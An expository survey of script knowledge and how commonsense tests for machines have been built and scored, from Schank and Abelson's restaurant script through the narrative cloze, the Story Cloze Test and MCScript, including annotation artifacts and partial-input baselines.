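# Testing Language Models on Script Knowledge and Everyday Commonsense

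## Scripts, and why everyday knowledge goes unsaid

A script is knowledge of how a familiar situation, called a scenario, usually unfolds. It covers which events happen, in what order, and who and what takes part. Most adults have scripts for eating in a restaurant, taking a bus and visiting a doctor. Scripts are one part of commonsense knowledge, the everyday knowledge that adults expect each other to have. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) turned to scripts in the 1970s, when they were trying to write programs that could understand simple stories. They have worked on and off since then on how to give machines this knowledge and how to check that machines have it. Both tasks have proved hard, largely because people seldom say or write what everyone already knows.

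*MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018), a reading test for machines, gives this example: "The waitress brought Rachel's order. She ate the food with great pleasure." Grammatically, "she" could be either Rachel or the waitress, and a rule that ties a pronoun to the subject of the previous sentence would pick the waitress. Readers pick Rachel because they use facts that the text leaves out. Rachel has an order, so she is probably a customer, and in a restaurant the customer eats the food that the waitress brings. Readers will also assume that there was a menu, that somebody cooked and that a bill is coming. All of these inferences hold only by default, since a waitress could eat a customer's dinner and the story could continue that way.

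### The restaurant script

Roger Schank, a computer scientist, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist, developed the theory behind the example at Yale. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script to account for knowledge of everyday situations, and their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, developed the idea at length. The restaurant was their standard case. The version below follows the one that *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) adapted from the book.

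| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter or waitress, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1: entering | The customer comes in, looks for a table, chooses a seat, walks over and sits |
| Scene 2: ordering | The customer reads the menu, makes a choice, signals the waitress and orders; she tells the cook, who prepares the food |
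| Scene 3: eating | The cook hands over the food, the waitress carries it to the table, the customer eats |
| Scene 4: exiting | The waitress writes the bill and brings it; the customer tips her, pays the cashier and goes |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more |

The order of the rows matters. Schank's 1975 workshop paper *Using Knowledge to Understand* described a script as a causal chain, in which each action creates the conditions for the next. The customer cannot order before the menu arrives, and the cook cannot start before receiving the order. Schank took eating and paying to define the restaurant script. The script can branch, since the customer may order from a waiter or pick up a tray in a cafeteria, and may pay at the till or at the table, but the branches meet again at eating and paying.

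Schank also described how a reader would use a script. In one story, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The first sentence matches the first action of the entering scene. Ordering matches the end of the second scene, and finding the hamburger tasteless implies the end of the third. The complaint matches nothing in the restaurant script, so the reader attaches a separate script for complaining at that point. The finished representation holds the whole restaurant script, including events that the story skipped, such as John sitting down. As evidence that readers do this, Schank noted that the story can use the phrases "the waitress" and "the chef" without having mentioned either person, because the script already includes them. The word "restaurant" alone does not call up the script, however. A sentence about a delivery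 of fuel oil to a restaurant should not lead anyone to expect a menu.

Schank and Abelson's group built a program on these lines, called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). In one of its stories, John ordered a hamburger, got a burnt one and left. Asked whether John had sat down, SAM answered "Probably". Asked whether he had paid, it answered no, because he was angry about the hamburger. SAM could give these good answers only because people had written the restaurant script into it by hand. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could write in every script that stories might need. They also thought that many stories do not follow scripts. Schank's example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand this without a script for becoming a supervisor, by working out what goal the arsenic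 could serve. Script knowledge therefore covers the routine part of everyday understanding, and a test of scripts leaves the rest of commonsense largely untested.

### Do people really have scripts?

Schank and Abelson had argued mostly from examples. The psychologists Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner ran seven experiments to test whether human memory behaves as the theory requires.

They first tested whether people agree on what happens in familiar activities. In one session, 161 Stanford students each listed, in order, about 20 actions for one of five activities. The 33 students assigned the restaurant mentioned actions 730 times in total, and only four of those mentions were of actions that no one else listed. For a visit to the doctor, with 24 lists, 36 of 528 mentions were unique. When the experimenters split the restaurant group in half, the frequencies with which the two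 halves mentioned each action correlated at 0.88. This agreement is impressive, though counting an action as shared when only two students listed it is lenient, and the experimenters had merged paraphrases before counting. Their strictest cutoff required between 55 and 75 percent of students to list an action, depending on the activity. Six restaurant actions met it: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

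In an earlier attempt at the same task, the experimenters told students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a doctor's visit, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. Students gave the routine actions only when the instructions explicitly asked for a list of them.

The memory experiments tested the more surprising prediction, that readers store events a text only implies. In one, 45 students read 18 short stories about routine activities. A story about a visit to the doctor might mention checking in with the receptionist but leave out the patient's arrival. Half an hour later, the students rated sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this") to 7 ("very sure I did"). Sentences from the stories averaged 5.46, script actions the stories had left out averaged 3.91, and false but plausible sentences averaged 1.71. When students had read three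 stories of the same type (doctor, dentist, chiropractor), the average for unstated actions rose to 4.81, while the other two averages hardly changed. The scale's midpoint is 4, so a rating of 3.91 means that readers of a single story were undecided about the unstated actions and did not confidently misremember them. Even so, the gap between 3.91 and 1.71 is large, and it is hard to explain unless readers had supplied the missing events themselves. A recall experiment with 18 other students gave a similar result. After the students read one story of a type, 19 percent of the actions they recalled were script actions the story had never stated, and after two stories the share was 31 percent.

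Order behaves similarly. Twelve students studied lists of 12 actions, each list on a deck of cards, with four of the actions out of their normal place. They then had to rebuild the order they had seen from shuffled cards. The misplaced actions drifted back toward their normal positions by 6.44 steps on average, out of a possible 13.5. In control lists with no natural order, such as the acts in a circus ring, the corresponding figure was 0.92. (A first version of this experiment had failed. With all 12 actions scrambled, students simply remembered that the list was a mess and rebuilt a mess.)

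These were small groups of American undergraduates, and Bower and colleagues claimed their lists were reliable only for a group that homogeneous. The tip and the separate cashier in the table above reflect a particular country and period. The false-memory result comes from more than one laboratory, since Graesser and colleagues found similar errors in 1979 and 1980, according to *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*.

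The experiments did undermine the idea that the mind stores a separate script for each activity. If the doctor and dentist scripts were stored separately, reading about one kind of visit should not make people misremember the other. Bower and colleagues proposed instead that a reader keeps a record of the sentences read and also activates a more general script for visiting any health professional. As the record fades, only the active entry in the general script is left, and the reader cannot tell from it which story activated it, or whether any story did. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, accepted this criticism, questioned whether people have a dentist script at all, and moved to a theory with several levels of generality. The looser sense of "script", as knowledge of the usual course of a situation however the mind stores it, is unaffected by this change, and it is the sense that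 later tests of machines need.

### Why nobody writes it down

The students who would not write a boring story were following a rule of conversation. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that speakers cooperate, and that they and their hearers rely on shared maxims. The maxim of quantity, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, is to be as informative as the conversation requires and no more. The requirement to say no more than necessary explains why scripts go unsaid. Bower and colleagues gave the example of eating soup. People write that a man ate his soup, but not that he picked up the spoon, dipped it in, lifted it and blew on it, because a reader who knows how to eat soup would find this tedious and faintly insulting.

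How much a speaker can leave out depends on what the speaker thinks the hearer already knows. Philosophers of language call this presumed shared information the common ground, a term that Stalnaker (2002) traced to Grice's lectures. It lets speakers leave out whole events. In an example from *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019), the successor to the test above, Rachel tells Max that she had a tasty steak at a new Argentinian restaurant, and Max asks, "What did you pay?" Rachel had not mentioned paying, but neither of them notices the gap because both know that diners pay.

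This is efficient for Rachel and Max, but it is a problem for anyone trying to learn about the world from text. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. At the time, many systems extracted general knowledge from text on the assumption that a claim is more likely to be true the more often it appears. Gordon and Van Durme checked this against Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, so going by the text alone, murder would seem nearly four times as common as breathing. "Blinked" occurred only 390,692 times, and "was late" occurred about 15 times as often as "was on time" (368,922 against 23,997).

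The counts are crude because they cover only one form of each word, so a count of "breathed" leaves out "was breathing" and "took a breath". Gordon and Van Durme also had no real-world frequencies for most of their examples, but where they did, the distortion was just as clear. In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Processing the text can add further distortions. When Gordon and Van Durme ran KNEXT, a program that turns sentences into general claims, over another large collection of text, it produced more claims about breathing than about murder, partly because a filter threw out any claim about murder without a victim.

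They traced the bias to Grice's maxim and to people's desire to be interesting. This explanation predicts that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence, so writers mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. It also predicts that writers will mention things people care about even when they are unsurprising, and leave out trivial oddities, such as a scratch on someone's arm. The size of the bias should also vary with the kind of text.

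Text still conveys some of this knowledge indirectly, and Gordon and Van Durme listed ways it does so. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the "but" implies that dropped glasses tend to break. "The tree had no branches" would be an odd thing to write unless trees usually had them. A learner that attends to such constructions can recover a good deal that nobody asserts. Gordon and Van Durme left open the empirical question of how much, and warned that at worst reporting bias might set an upper limit on what anyone can learn from text. Researchers have since tested directly whether modern language models overcome this bias.

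People can put some of their unstated knowledge into words when asked, but not all of it. A diner who does not mention paying could mention it at any time, and the Stanford students wrote out the restaurant script easily once somebody asked in the right way. The philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in the knowledge people cannot put into words even when asked. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognize a face among thousands but cannot explain how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge*, uses the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean, and who is normally unaware of following any such rule.

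"Tacit knowledge" usually covers both what people could state but don't and what they struggle to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Philosophers have proposed criteria for ascribing it to language models too. People can state most of what they know about scripts, which is why researchers can hire ordinary people to write stories, questions and answers about them. Knowledge like the cyclist's is much harder to put into a written question, so written tests of commonsense mostly cover knowledge that people could state but usually don't.

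### Turning the knowledge into a score

Most of the machines that now take these tests are language models. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that the tokens which actually come next receive higher probabilities. To get the probability of a longer continuation, one multiplies. If the context is $c$ and the continuation consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

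$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

If a model gives the first of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and then gives the second a probability of 0.2, the pair has a probability of 0.1. Each extra token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so long continuations tend to get low probabilities just because they are long. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens. Choosing the answer with the highest value is called log-likelihood scoring.

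In this way a model learns what people write next, which reporting bias distorts. After a sentence about a man walking into a room, the text is unlikely to continue with "he breathed", even though he certainly did. Tests avoid some of this distortion by giving the model a fixed set of answers to compare. In a multiple-choice item, the test-taker sees a question, often with a story, and picks one of $k$ options. The wrong options are called distractors. One MCScript item has a story in which someone buys an oak and plants it in the garden. The story never mentions a hole, but the question is what they used to dig it, and the options are a shovel and bare hands.

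Somebody who knows nothing and picks at random will get $1/k$ of such items right. This is the chance level, and with two options it is 50 percent, so raw accuracy flatters the test-taker. The usual repair assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a fraction $p$ of the items and guesses blindly on the others. Accuracy is then $a = p + (1-p)/k$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

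With 80 percent accuracy on two-option items, $p$ is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or 60 percent. This formula assumes that test-takers guess blindly when they don't know the answer. A test-taker who can rule out a silly distractor, or who has noticed that right answers tend to be longer, beats chance without the knowledge being tested, which inflates $p$.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the human baseline, the accuracy of people on the same items. People also miss questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so the baseline indicates how much of the model's remaining error may come from flaws in the test. The baseline depends on who the people were and how hard they tried.

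The second is the partial-input baseline, the score of a model that sees only part of each item. If a model that sees only the options scores well above chance, the options must contain clues to the correct answers. The result is harder to interpret when only the story is hidden. Ostermann and colleagues quote a question from MCScript that asks where the people in a story washed their hair. The answer is almost always "in the shower", whatever the story, so a model can get it right without reading the text. It might do so because it knows how people wash, or because "shower" was the right answer to similar questions in its training data, and the score is the same either way.

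## Predicting the missing event, 2008 to 2017

Schank and Abelson had conceded that nobody could write out every script by hand. By the 2000s, computers could parse millions of news articles, and researchers tried to extract scripts from text automatically. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (Chambers and Jurafsky, 2008) set the pattern for this work and proposed a way to score it. Over the next decade, researchers argued mostly about whether the score measured knowledge of scripts.

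### Scripts from a million news articles

Chambers and Jurafsky's method follows one person, the protagonist, through an article and collects the verbs attached to that person. In one example, McCann, a football player, throws two interceptions. A man named Toledo pulls him aside and tells him he will start, and McCann completes his first two passes. The method records each event as a verb plus the protagonist's grammatical relation to it: (threw, subject), (pulled, object), (told, object), (start, subject), (completed, subject). The relation preserves who did what to whom. If one person pushes another, for instance, the object of "push" is likely to be the subject of "fall".

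Chambers and Jurafsky called a set of such events, partly ordered in time, a narrative chain. A chain contains much less information than the restaurant script of the 1970s, since it has one participant and no props, entry conditions or causes.

To decide which events belong together, the program counts how often two events share a protagonist and compares this with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

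$$\mathrm{pmi}(e_1, e_2) = \log \frac{P(e_1, e_2)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)}$$

Here $P(e_1, e_2)$ is the share of all event pairs with a common protagonist that consist of $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $P(e_1)$ and $P(e_2)$ are the shares of the two events on their own. PMI is zero if the events are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. When an event is missing from a chain, the program scores each candidate $f$ by adding up its PMI with the events that remain:

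$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{pmi}(e_i, f)$$

Suppose a diner orders and eats, and a third event is missing. In an invented set of 10,000 event pairs, ordering makes up 1 percent of events, eating 2 percent, paying 1 percent and saying something 20 percent.

| Pair | Expected by chance | Counted | Ratio | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order, pay | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.30 |
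| eat, pay | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| order, say | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| eat, say | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Paying scores 3.69 and saying scores −0.69, so the program ranks paying first. Diners in this imaginary corpus say things more often than they pay, but saying scores lower because people in news stories say things all the time.

Chambers and Jurafsky called their test the narrative cloze. In the original cloze test, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953, the test-taker fills in words missing from sentences. For the narrative cloze, Chambers and Jurafsky extracted the protagonist's events by hand from 69 news stories, removed one event at a time and had the program rank every candidate for the gap. This gave 740 tests. The score was the average position of the correct event in a list of about 9,000 verbs, so lower was better.

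They trained the program on about a million news articles. A baseline that counted any two verbs in the same article, whoever they were about, placed the correct verb at position 1,826 on average. Counting only verbs that shared a protagonist improved the average by 36.5 percent, to 1,160. When the program also had to guess the grammatical relation, the average was 1,908, which is not comparable with the other two figures because the candidates were different.

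Random guessing would give an average position of about 4,500, so the program had learned something, but an average of 1,160 is still far from identifying the missing event. Chambers and Jurafsky offered the test as a way to compare systems and did not claim that people could solve it. Few readers who knew only that somebody was pulled aside, was told something, and started and completed something would think of "threw".

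The learned chains depended on the source text. After "pleaded", "admits" and "convicted", the program's top suggestion was, correctly, that somebody sentenced the protagonist. A chain about employment also included being born, graduating and dying, because newspapers print obituaries. As expected from reporting bias, newswire has many arrests and resignations but very few ordinary lunches. *Learning to predict script events from domain specific text* (Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues, 2015) used stories from a website called "Dinners from Hell" to learn the restaurant script with these methods.

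### Asking people for the steps

In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, Regneri, Koller and Pinkal (2010) asked people directly instead of using newspapers, because they expected to find little in text about scripts that everyone shares, such as the one for shopping. They chose 22 scenarios and paid 25 people per scenario, through the online labor market Amazon Mechanical Turk, to list between 5 and 16 typical steps in order. Bower and colleagues had collected similar lists from students to study memory, but Regneri and colleagues wanted them as input for a program.

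People skipped a scenario 57 times, mostly because they did not know how it went, which left 493 lists. The researchers discarded 15 percent of these because the English was broken or the writer had misunderstood the task. The lists contain details that a reporter would leave out. One person's 16-step account of a fast-food restaurant includes listening to the cashier repeat the order, swiping a credit card, standing off to the side and waiting for a number, but it ends before the person eats. Another person's account has seven steps and ends with eating.

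This variety made the lists hard to combine, since 93 percent of the step descriptions occurred only once. Regneri and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to line up DNA sequences. The program places the lists side by side and inserts gaps so that similar steps fall in the same row. It adds a penalty for each gap and for each pairing of steps with different meanings, looks for an arrangement with a low total penalty, and treats each row as one event. Position in the list helps it separate similar phrases such as "wait in line", which comes before ordering, and "wait for my order", which comes after.

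Regneri and colleagues asked people whether pairs of phrases from ten scenarios not used in development described the same event, and which event normally came first. They scored the program by F-score, which combines the share of its claims that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. On order, the program scored 0.78, against 0.90 for individual human raters and 0.66 for a method that grouped phrases by meaning alone. On whether two phrases described the same event, the scores were 0.73, 0.82 and 0.56. The program did worse when steps can happen in different orders, as in cooking scrambled eggs, because the alignment assumes one fixed order.

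Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to 40 scenarios in *DeScript*, with about 100 lists each and 3,948 in total. They paid other workers to mark which steps in different lists matched. Here, too, people stated what texts usually leave implicit. For baking a cake, they mentioned greasing the pan, setting the timer and sticking in a toothpick to see whether the cake is done. Some people preheat the oven before mixing the ingredients and others afterwards.

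People also share some scripts more than others. Wanzare and colleagues measured the word overlap between two people's lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.46 for taking a shower and 0.20 for renovating a room. About a tenth of the steps that expert annotators examined were unusable, either because only one person gave them or because they were not part of the script. One person describing a bus ride, for example, listed praying that the bus would be on time.

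Lists like these are a much better record of everyday scripts than chains from newswire, but somebody has to choose every scenario in advance and pay for it. The lists also weren't a test that any program could take, so researchers kept using the narrative cloze to compare systems.

### The trouble with "said"

In *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015) noticed that predicting a missing event from its neighbors is very close to what a language model does with words. They treated each event as a word and each chain as a sentence, and trained a simple language model on 16.7 million chains from the New York Times. They compared it with earlier methods on 17,836 cloze tests, with 12,452 candidates for each gap.

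| Method | Average position of the correct event | Correct event in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, as in Chambers and Jurafsky | 1,115 | 11.6% |
| Most frequent events first, ignoring the chain | 400 | 29.5% |
| Language model using the four preceding events | 292 | 36.6% |

The language model won easily, but the middle row is more damaging. A method that gives the same list of common events every time, without looking at the story, did far better than the method built to learn scripts. Rudinger and colleagues had even tuned the PMI method's settings for each measure, but not the language model's. They concluded that either language models are a better way to learn scripts or the narrative cloze is not a suitable test of script knowledge, and they left it to others to find out which.

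Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, argued for another explanation, that the test had changed. In his account, the changes began with a 2012 paper by Jans and colleagues and spread to most later work. Researchers extracted the chains with parsing software instead of by hand, so the tests contained the software's mistakes. They gave systems the missing event's position in the text, which suits a language model but provides little information about the order of events in the world. They also tested the chains of every person or thing in an article instead of only the central one, and kept repeated events.

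That last change, counting repeated events, matters most because news stories so often report what people said. Variants of "said" made up 20 percent of the data. Chambers gives an example chain of ten events in which the same person "said" something five times. A program that always answers "said" gets half of those gaps right. In the 2008 version of the test, which counted each event once, it would get one in six.

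PMI has the opposite bias, toward rare events. In the invented corpus above, suppose two events each make up 0.02 percent of all events and share a protagonist once. We would expect 0.0004 such pairs by chance, so the ratio is 2,500 and the PMI is 7.8, far above the score for paying. A single coincidence can therefore put a rare event at the top of the list. Chambers and Jurafsky had used a discount to limit this problem.

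Chambers tested the PMI method on 1,000 automatically extracted chains. It had the correct event among its top 50 guesses in 3.8 percent of tests, and in 39.1 percent when he removed rare events from the candidates. Always guessing the most frequent events scored 33.8 percent, and a simple model based on which event tends to follow which scored 46.5 percent. In one chain about a player who had scored and headed the ball, the PMI method guessed "beat", "played" and "missed", while the most-frequent-events method guessed "said", "have" and "had".

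This explains much of the contradiction between published results. Chambers showed that a program can score well on the automatic version of the test by learning which verbs are common in news. He did not show that PMI learns scripts better than a language model does, because he ran his comparison on that same version. He recommended building the tests by hand around the core events of a script and leaving out verbs of reporting.

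### Five options, then two

Researchers could also make the test easier to interpret by giving systems a short list of answers. Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016) did this in *What Happens Next?* with the multiple-choice narrative cloze. A system sees a chain of events and five candidates for the next one. One candidate is the event that came next in the article, and the other four come from random places in the corpus, with the names changed to fit. In one item, a man named Giardino has attended a reunion, held a position, led an effort and proposed a cut. The options include driving a mile, discovering the truth and modernizing a procedure.

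The five-option format also let systems use more than the verb. The event chains of 2008 treated performing a play and performing surgery as the same event, but a system choosing among options can compare whole events, including their objects. Granroth-Wilding and Clark also removed the ten most frequent events from the test. The PMI method got 30.5 percent of items right, and their best model, a neural network that combined each verb with its subject and objects, got 49.6 percent. Random guessing would get 20 percent, and correcting for it lowers the scores to about 13 and 37 percent.

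Granroth-Wilding and Clark did not measure how well people do, though informal trials convinced them that errors in the extracted events were not common enough to spoil the comparison. The random distractors are a bigger weakness. A candidate from an unrelated article is often about another subject, so a system can score well by identifying which events belong to the same topic, without using their order. Granroth-Wilding and Clark acknowledged that their models ignored order and might suggest living as the event after dying. *EventFormer* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later adapted the task to video, again dropping the options and requiring systems to predict the event directly.

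Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, replaced newspaper text with ROCStories, about 50,000 five-sentence stories of everyday life that they paid 932 people on Mechanical Turk to write. Each story needed a beginning, an ending and something happening in between. When other workers were given shuffled sentences from stories by the most reliable writers, they restored the exact original order 95 percent of the time, so the events follow an order that people recognize.

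To build the Story Cloze Test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues showed workers the first four sentences of 13,500 stories and asked them to write a right ending and a wrong ending for each. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and make sense on their own. Three other workers then judged each completed story, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 cases in which all three accepted the right ending and none accepted the wrong one. In one case, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that they become good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hates her roommate.

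People scored 100 percent because the selection had removed every case on which people disagreed. Always choosing the first ending gave 51.3 percent. Two versions of the narrative chain method got 47.8 and 49.4 percent, no better than guessing. Both used only verbs and grammatical relations, so they could not distinguish going to a homeless shelter from going to the beach. The best system, a neural network trained on ROCStories to match endings to stories, reached 58.5 percent.

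Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that a system could not do well on the test without some deeper understanding of stories. They had considered whether the endings alone might give the answer away. For example, "He was mad after he won" is less likely than "He was cheerful after he won" whatever the story, and the instructions to workers were meant to make such pairs rare. They also ran a baseline that ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more search-engine hits. It scored 52.0 percent, close to chance, which suggested that the endings alone did not give the answer away.

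In 2017 the Story Cloze Test was used for a competition with eight entrants, described in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017). *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) examined how workers had written the endings. It found that people write differently when they finish their own story, add a sensible ending to a stranger's story, or add an ending that deliberately does not fit. A simple linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of writing style, could tell the three kinds of ending apart without seeing the story. Combining the style features with a language model's predictions gave the best result on the test at that time.

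Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, measured how much a story's first four sentences help a model choose the right ending. They trained a neural network only on the validation set, a portion of the test cases set aside for tuning, so that it could learn from wrong endings, which the 50,000 training stories lack. The network got 74.7 percent of the test right. Trained on the endings alone, it still got 72.5 percent, so the four sentences added about two points.

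They estimated that people shown only the endings would get 78 percent. The clues included sentiment (Karen hating her roommate, for example), negation, and how likely an ending was regardless of the story. Researchers use the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that a dataset's writers leave by accident. A few prolific workers may have made these patterns stronger. One person wrote 1,461 of the original 13,500 cases, so that writer's habits could appear in about a tenth of them.

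A system can also choose an ending because it is more likely in general. This draws on commonsense knowledge, such as that winners are usually cheerful, so it is more legitimate than counting negations, but it does not require following the story. The search-engine baseline was too crude to detect any of these clues, so its near-chance score was poor evidence that the endings were free of them. If people really can reach 78 percent without the stories, then Cai and colleagues' 2017 network did worse with the full story than people can do without it.

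## MCScript and MCScript2.0, 2018 to 2019

Mostafazadeh and colleagues had built the Story Cloze Test to cover everyday life in general. Meanwhile, Ostermann and colleagues at Saarland University in Germany were working on a test of scripts in particular. Researchers had mostly tested script knowledge by having programs order events or predict a missing one, but the Saarland group thought these tasks lacked a clear connection to practical uses of language systems. They wanted a reading test with ordinary stories and questions, some of which required script knowledge to answer. Their first version, MCScript, did not work as intended, and they rebuilt it a year later as MCScript2.0.

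### Questions written without a story

The hard part was getting people to write questions whose answers are not in the story. The researchers tried three methods in pilot studies. In the first, people wrote questions and answers while looking at a story, but too many of the results stuck closely to its wording. In the second, the researchers took questions written for one story and attached them to another story about the same scenario. More of these required inference, but most made no sense because they asked about details found only in the original story. In the third, which worked, writers saw only a scenario, such as eating in a restaurant, and wrote questions that would suit many stories about it.

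For the full dataset, the researchers chose 110 scenarios, most from existing script collections such as those of Regneri and Wanzare. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote about 20 stories for each, "as if explaining it to a child", which produced simple and explicit texts averaging 196 words. Ten workers per scenario then wrote questions, imagining that they had told a child such a story and wanted to check the child's understanding. Each wrote 15 questions: three about time, three about people or details, three about how or why something happened, and six of any kind. The researchers asked for this many so that writers would have to go beyond the obvious questions.

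The researchers then paired each story with 15 random questions from its scenario, and five workers judged each pair. Workers could label a question text-based (the story contains the answer), script-based (the answer requires commonsense knowledge), unknown (there is no way to tell the answer) or unfitting (the question makes no sense for the story). Workers who chose text-based or script-based also wrote a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Those who chose unknown or unfitting had to write a new question, so that rejecting a question did not save them any work. The researchers kept a question if at least three of the five workers labeled it text-based or at least three labeled it script-based.

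After a manual check, 13,939 questions remained, of which 27.4 percent were script-based. The method was designed to produce questions that go beyond the text, but the text answers most of them. The script-based questions include the one about the tool used to plant the oak and another on the same story about when the man planted the tree, with the options "after watering it" and "after taking it home". Others ask whether somebody had to pay to borrow a library book, and whether a shower took a few minutes or a few hours.

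Each question now had several right and several wrong answers, and the researchers kept one of each. They chose the wrong answer that workers had given most often, and the right answer that shared the fewest words with the story, to defeat programs that only match words. As a result, a program that always picked the answer with more words from the story got 54.4 percent, barely above chance.

### Stock answers

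Two trained annotators answered the whole test set and got 98.2 percent right. The researchers' own best program, the attentive reader, is a neural network that weights each word of the story by its relevance to the question, then scores each answer against the weighted story. It got 72.0 percent right overall. It did better on script-based questions (75.2 percent) than on text-based ones (70.9 percent), even though script-based questions should be harder because their answers are not in the story.

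Ostermann and colleagues attribute this to how the questions were written. The question writers had only the scenario in mind, so they asked about things that are the same in almost every story about it, and the network could memorize the usual answers during training. The researchers also examined which words the network gave weight to and found that it mostly failed to pick out the relevant part of the story, even when the answer was there word for word.

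The label "script-based" therefore means only that at least three people could not find the answer in the story and relied on what they already knew. A program trained on thousands of similar questions may reach the answer another way.

MCScript was the basis of a contest at SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language-processing systems. Twenty-four teams entered and 11 described their systems. *SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Ostermann, Roth and colleagues, 2018) ranks the entry from Yuanfudao Research in Beijing first among those 11, with 83.95 percent. Another system was slightly ahead on the full leaderboard. *HFL-RC System at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2018) reports that it scored 84.13 percent with a neural network that used no outside knowledge, such as script collections. That score came from a vote among seven copies of the network, and a single copy scored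 80.94 percent.

Seven of the 11 ranked systems did better on script-based questions than on text-based ones, as the attentive reader model had. The top three did not, mainly because they were much better at text-based questions. Yuanfudao's system and the fourth-place system both got 82 percent of the script-based questions right, though the fourth-place system was nine points behind overall. For 19.3 percent of the questions, all 11 systems chose the correct answer. Many of these questions had the answer literally in the story, and many others, such as whether it took a few minutes or a few hours to pump up some tires, had a stock answer.

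The organizers encouraged teams to use collections of script knowledge, but only three of the 11 teams used any commonsense resource. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, used ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge with about 8 million nodes and 21 million labeled links. For each word in the story, their network, TriAN, checked whether ConceptNet linked it to any word in the question or the answer, and took the type of link as an extra input. If there were several links, it used one at random. This input shows how two words are related but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged, doesn't let the network reason from one fact to another. Removing ConceptNet lowered the accuracy of a single network from 81.94 to 81.08 percent. Removing the network's earlier training on RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 questions from reading examinations, instead lowered it to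 80.51 percent. Another team used DeScript, the collection of step lists described above, and gained at most 0.3 points from it.

The team from MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, came second in the organizers' ranking with 82.27 percent. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2018) had sorted a sample of the questions by the kind of inference they required and concluded that sources of knowledge outside the story were unnecessary. They subtitled their paper, *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, "Commonsense Reasoning without Commonsense Knowledge".

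Their system combined two neural networks with logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. The classifier's features were the lengths of the texts, the number of words they shared, and the presence of particular words or word pairs. For example, it learned positive weights for "yes" and "narrator" and a negative weight for "neighbor". These weights reflect annotation artifacts. Most of the stories are in the first person, so the answer to a "who" question is very often the narrator. The classifier scored 79.66 percent by itself, which would have placed fourth in the contest.

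Merkhofer and colleagues also trained two partial-input baselines on MCScript, one that saw only the two options and one that saw the options and the question but not the story. They tested both on the development (validation) set. The accuracies in the table are corrected for guessing as before, so an accuracy of $a$ on two-option questions becomes $2a - 1$.

| Test-taker | Questions | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
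|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | Development | 71.9% | 43.8% |
| Question and options, no story | Development | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| MITRE's full system | Development | 85.1% | 70.2% |
| MITRE's full system | Test | 82.3% | 64.5% |
| Yuanfudao | Test | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| People | Test | 98.2% | 96.4% |

On the development set, a network that wasn't given the story reached about two thirds of the full system's corrected score. The Story Cloze Test had the same problem, since a network given only the endings did nearly as well as one given everything.

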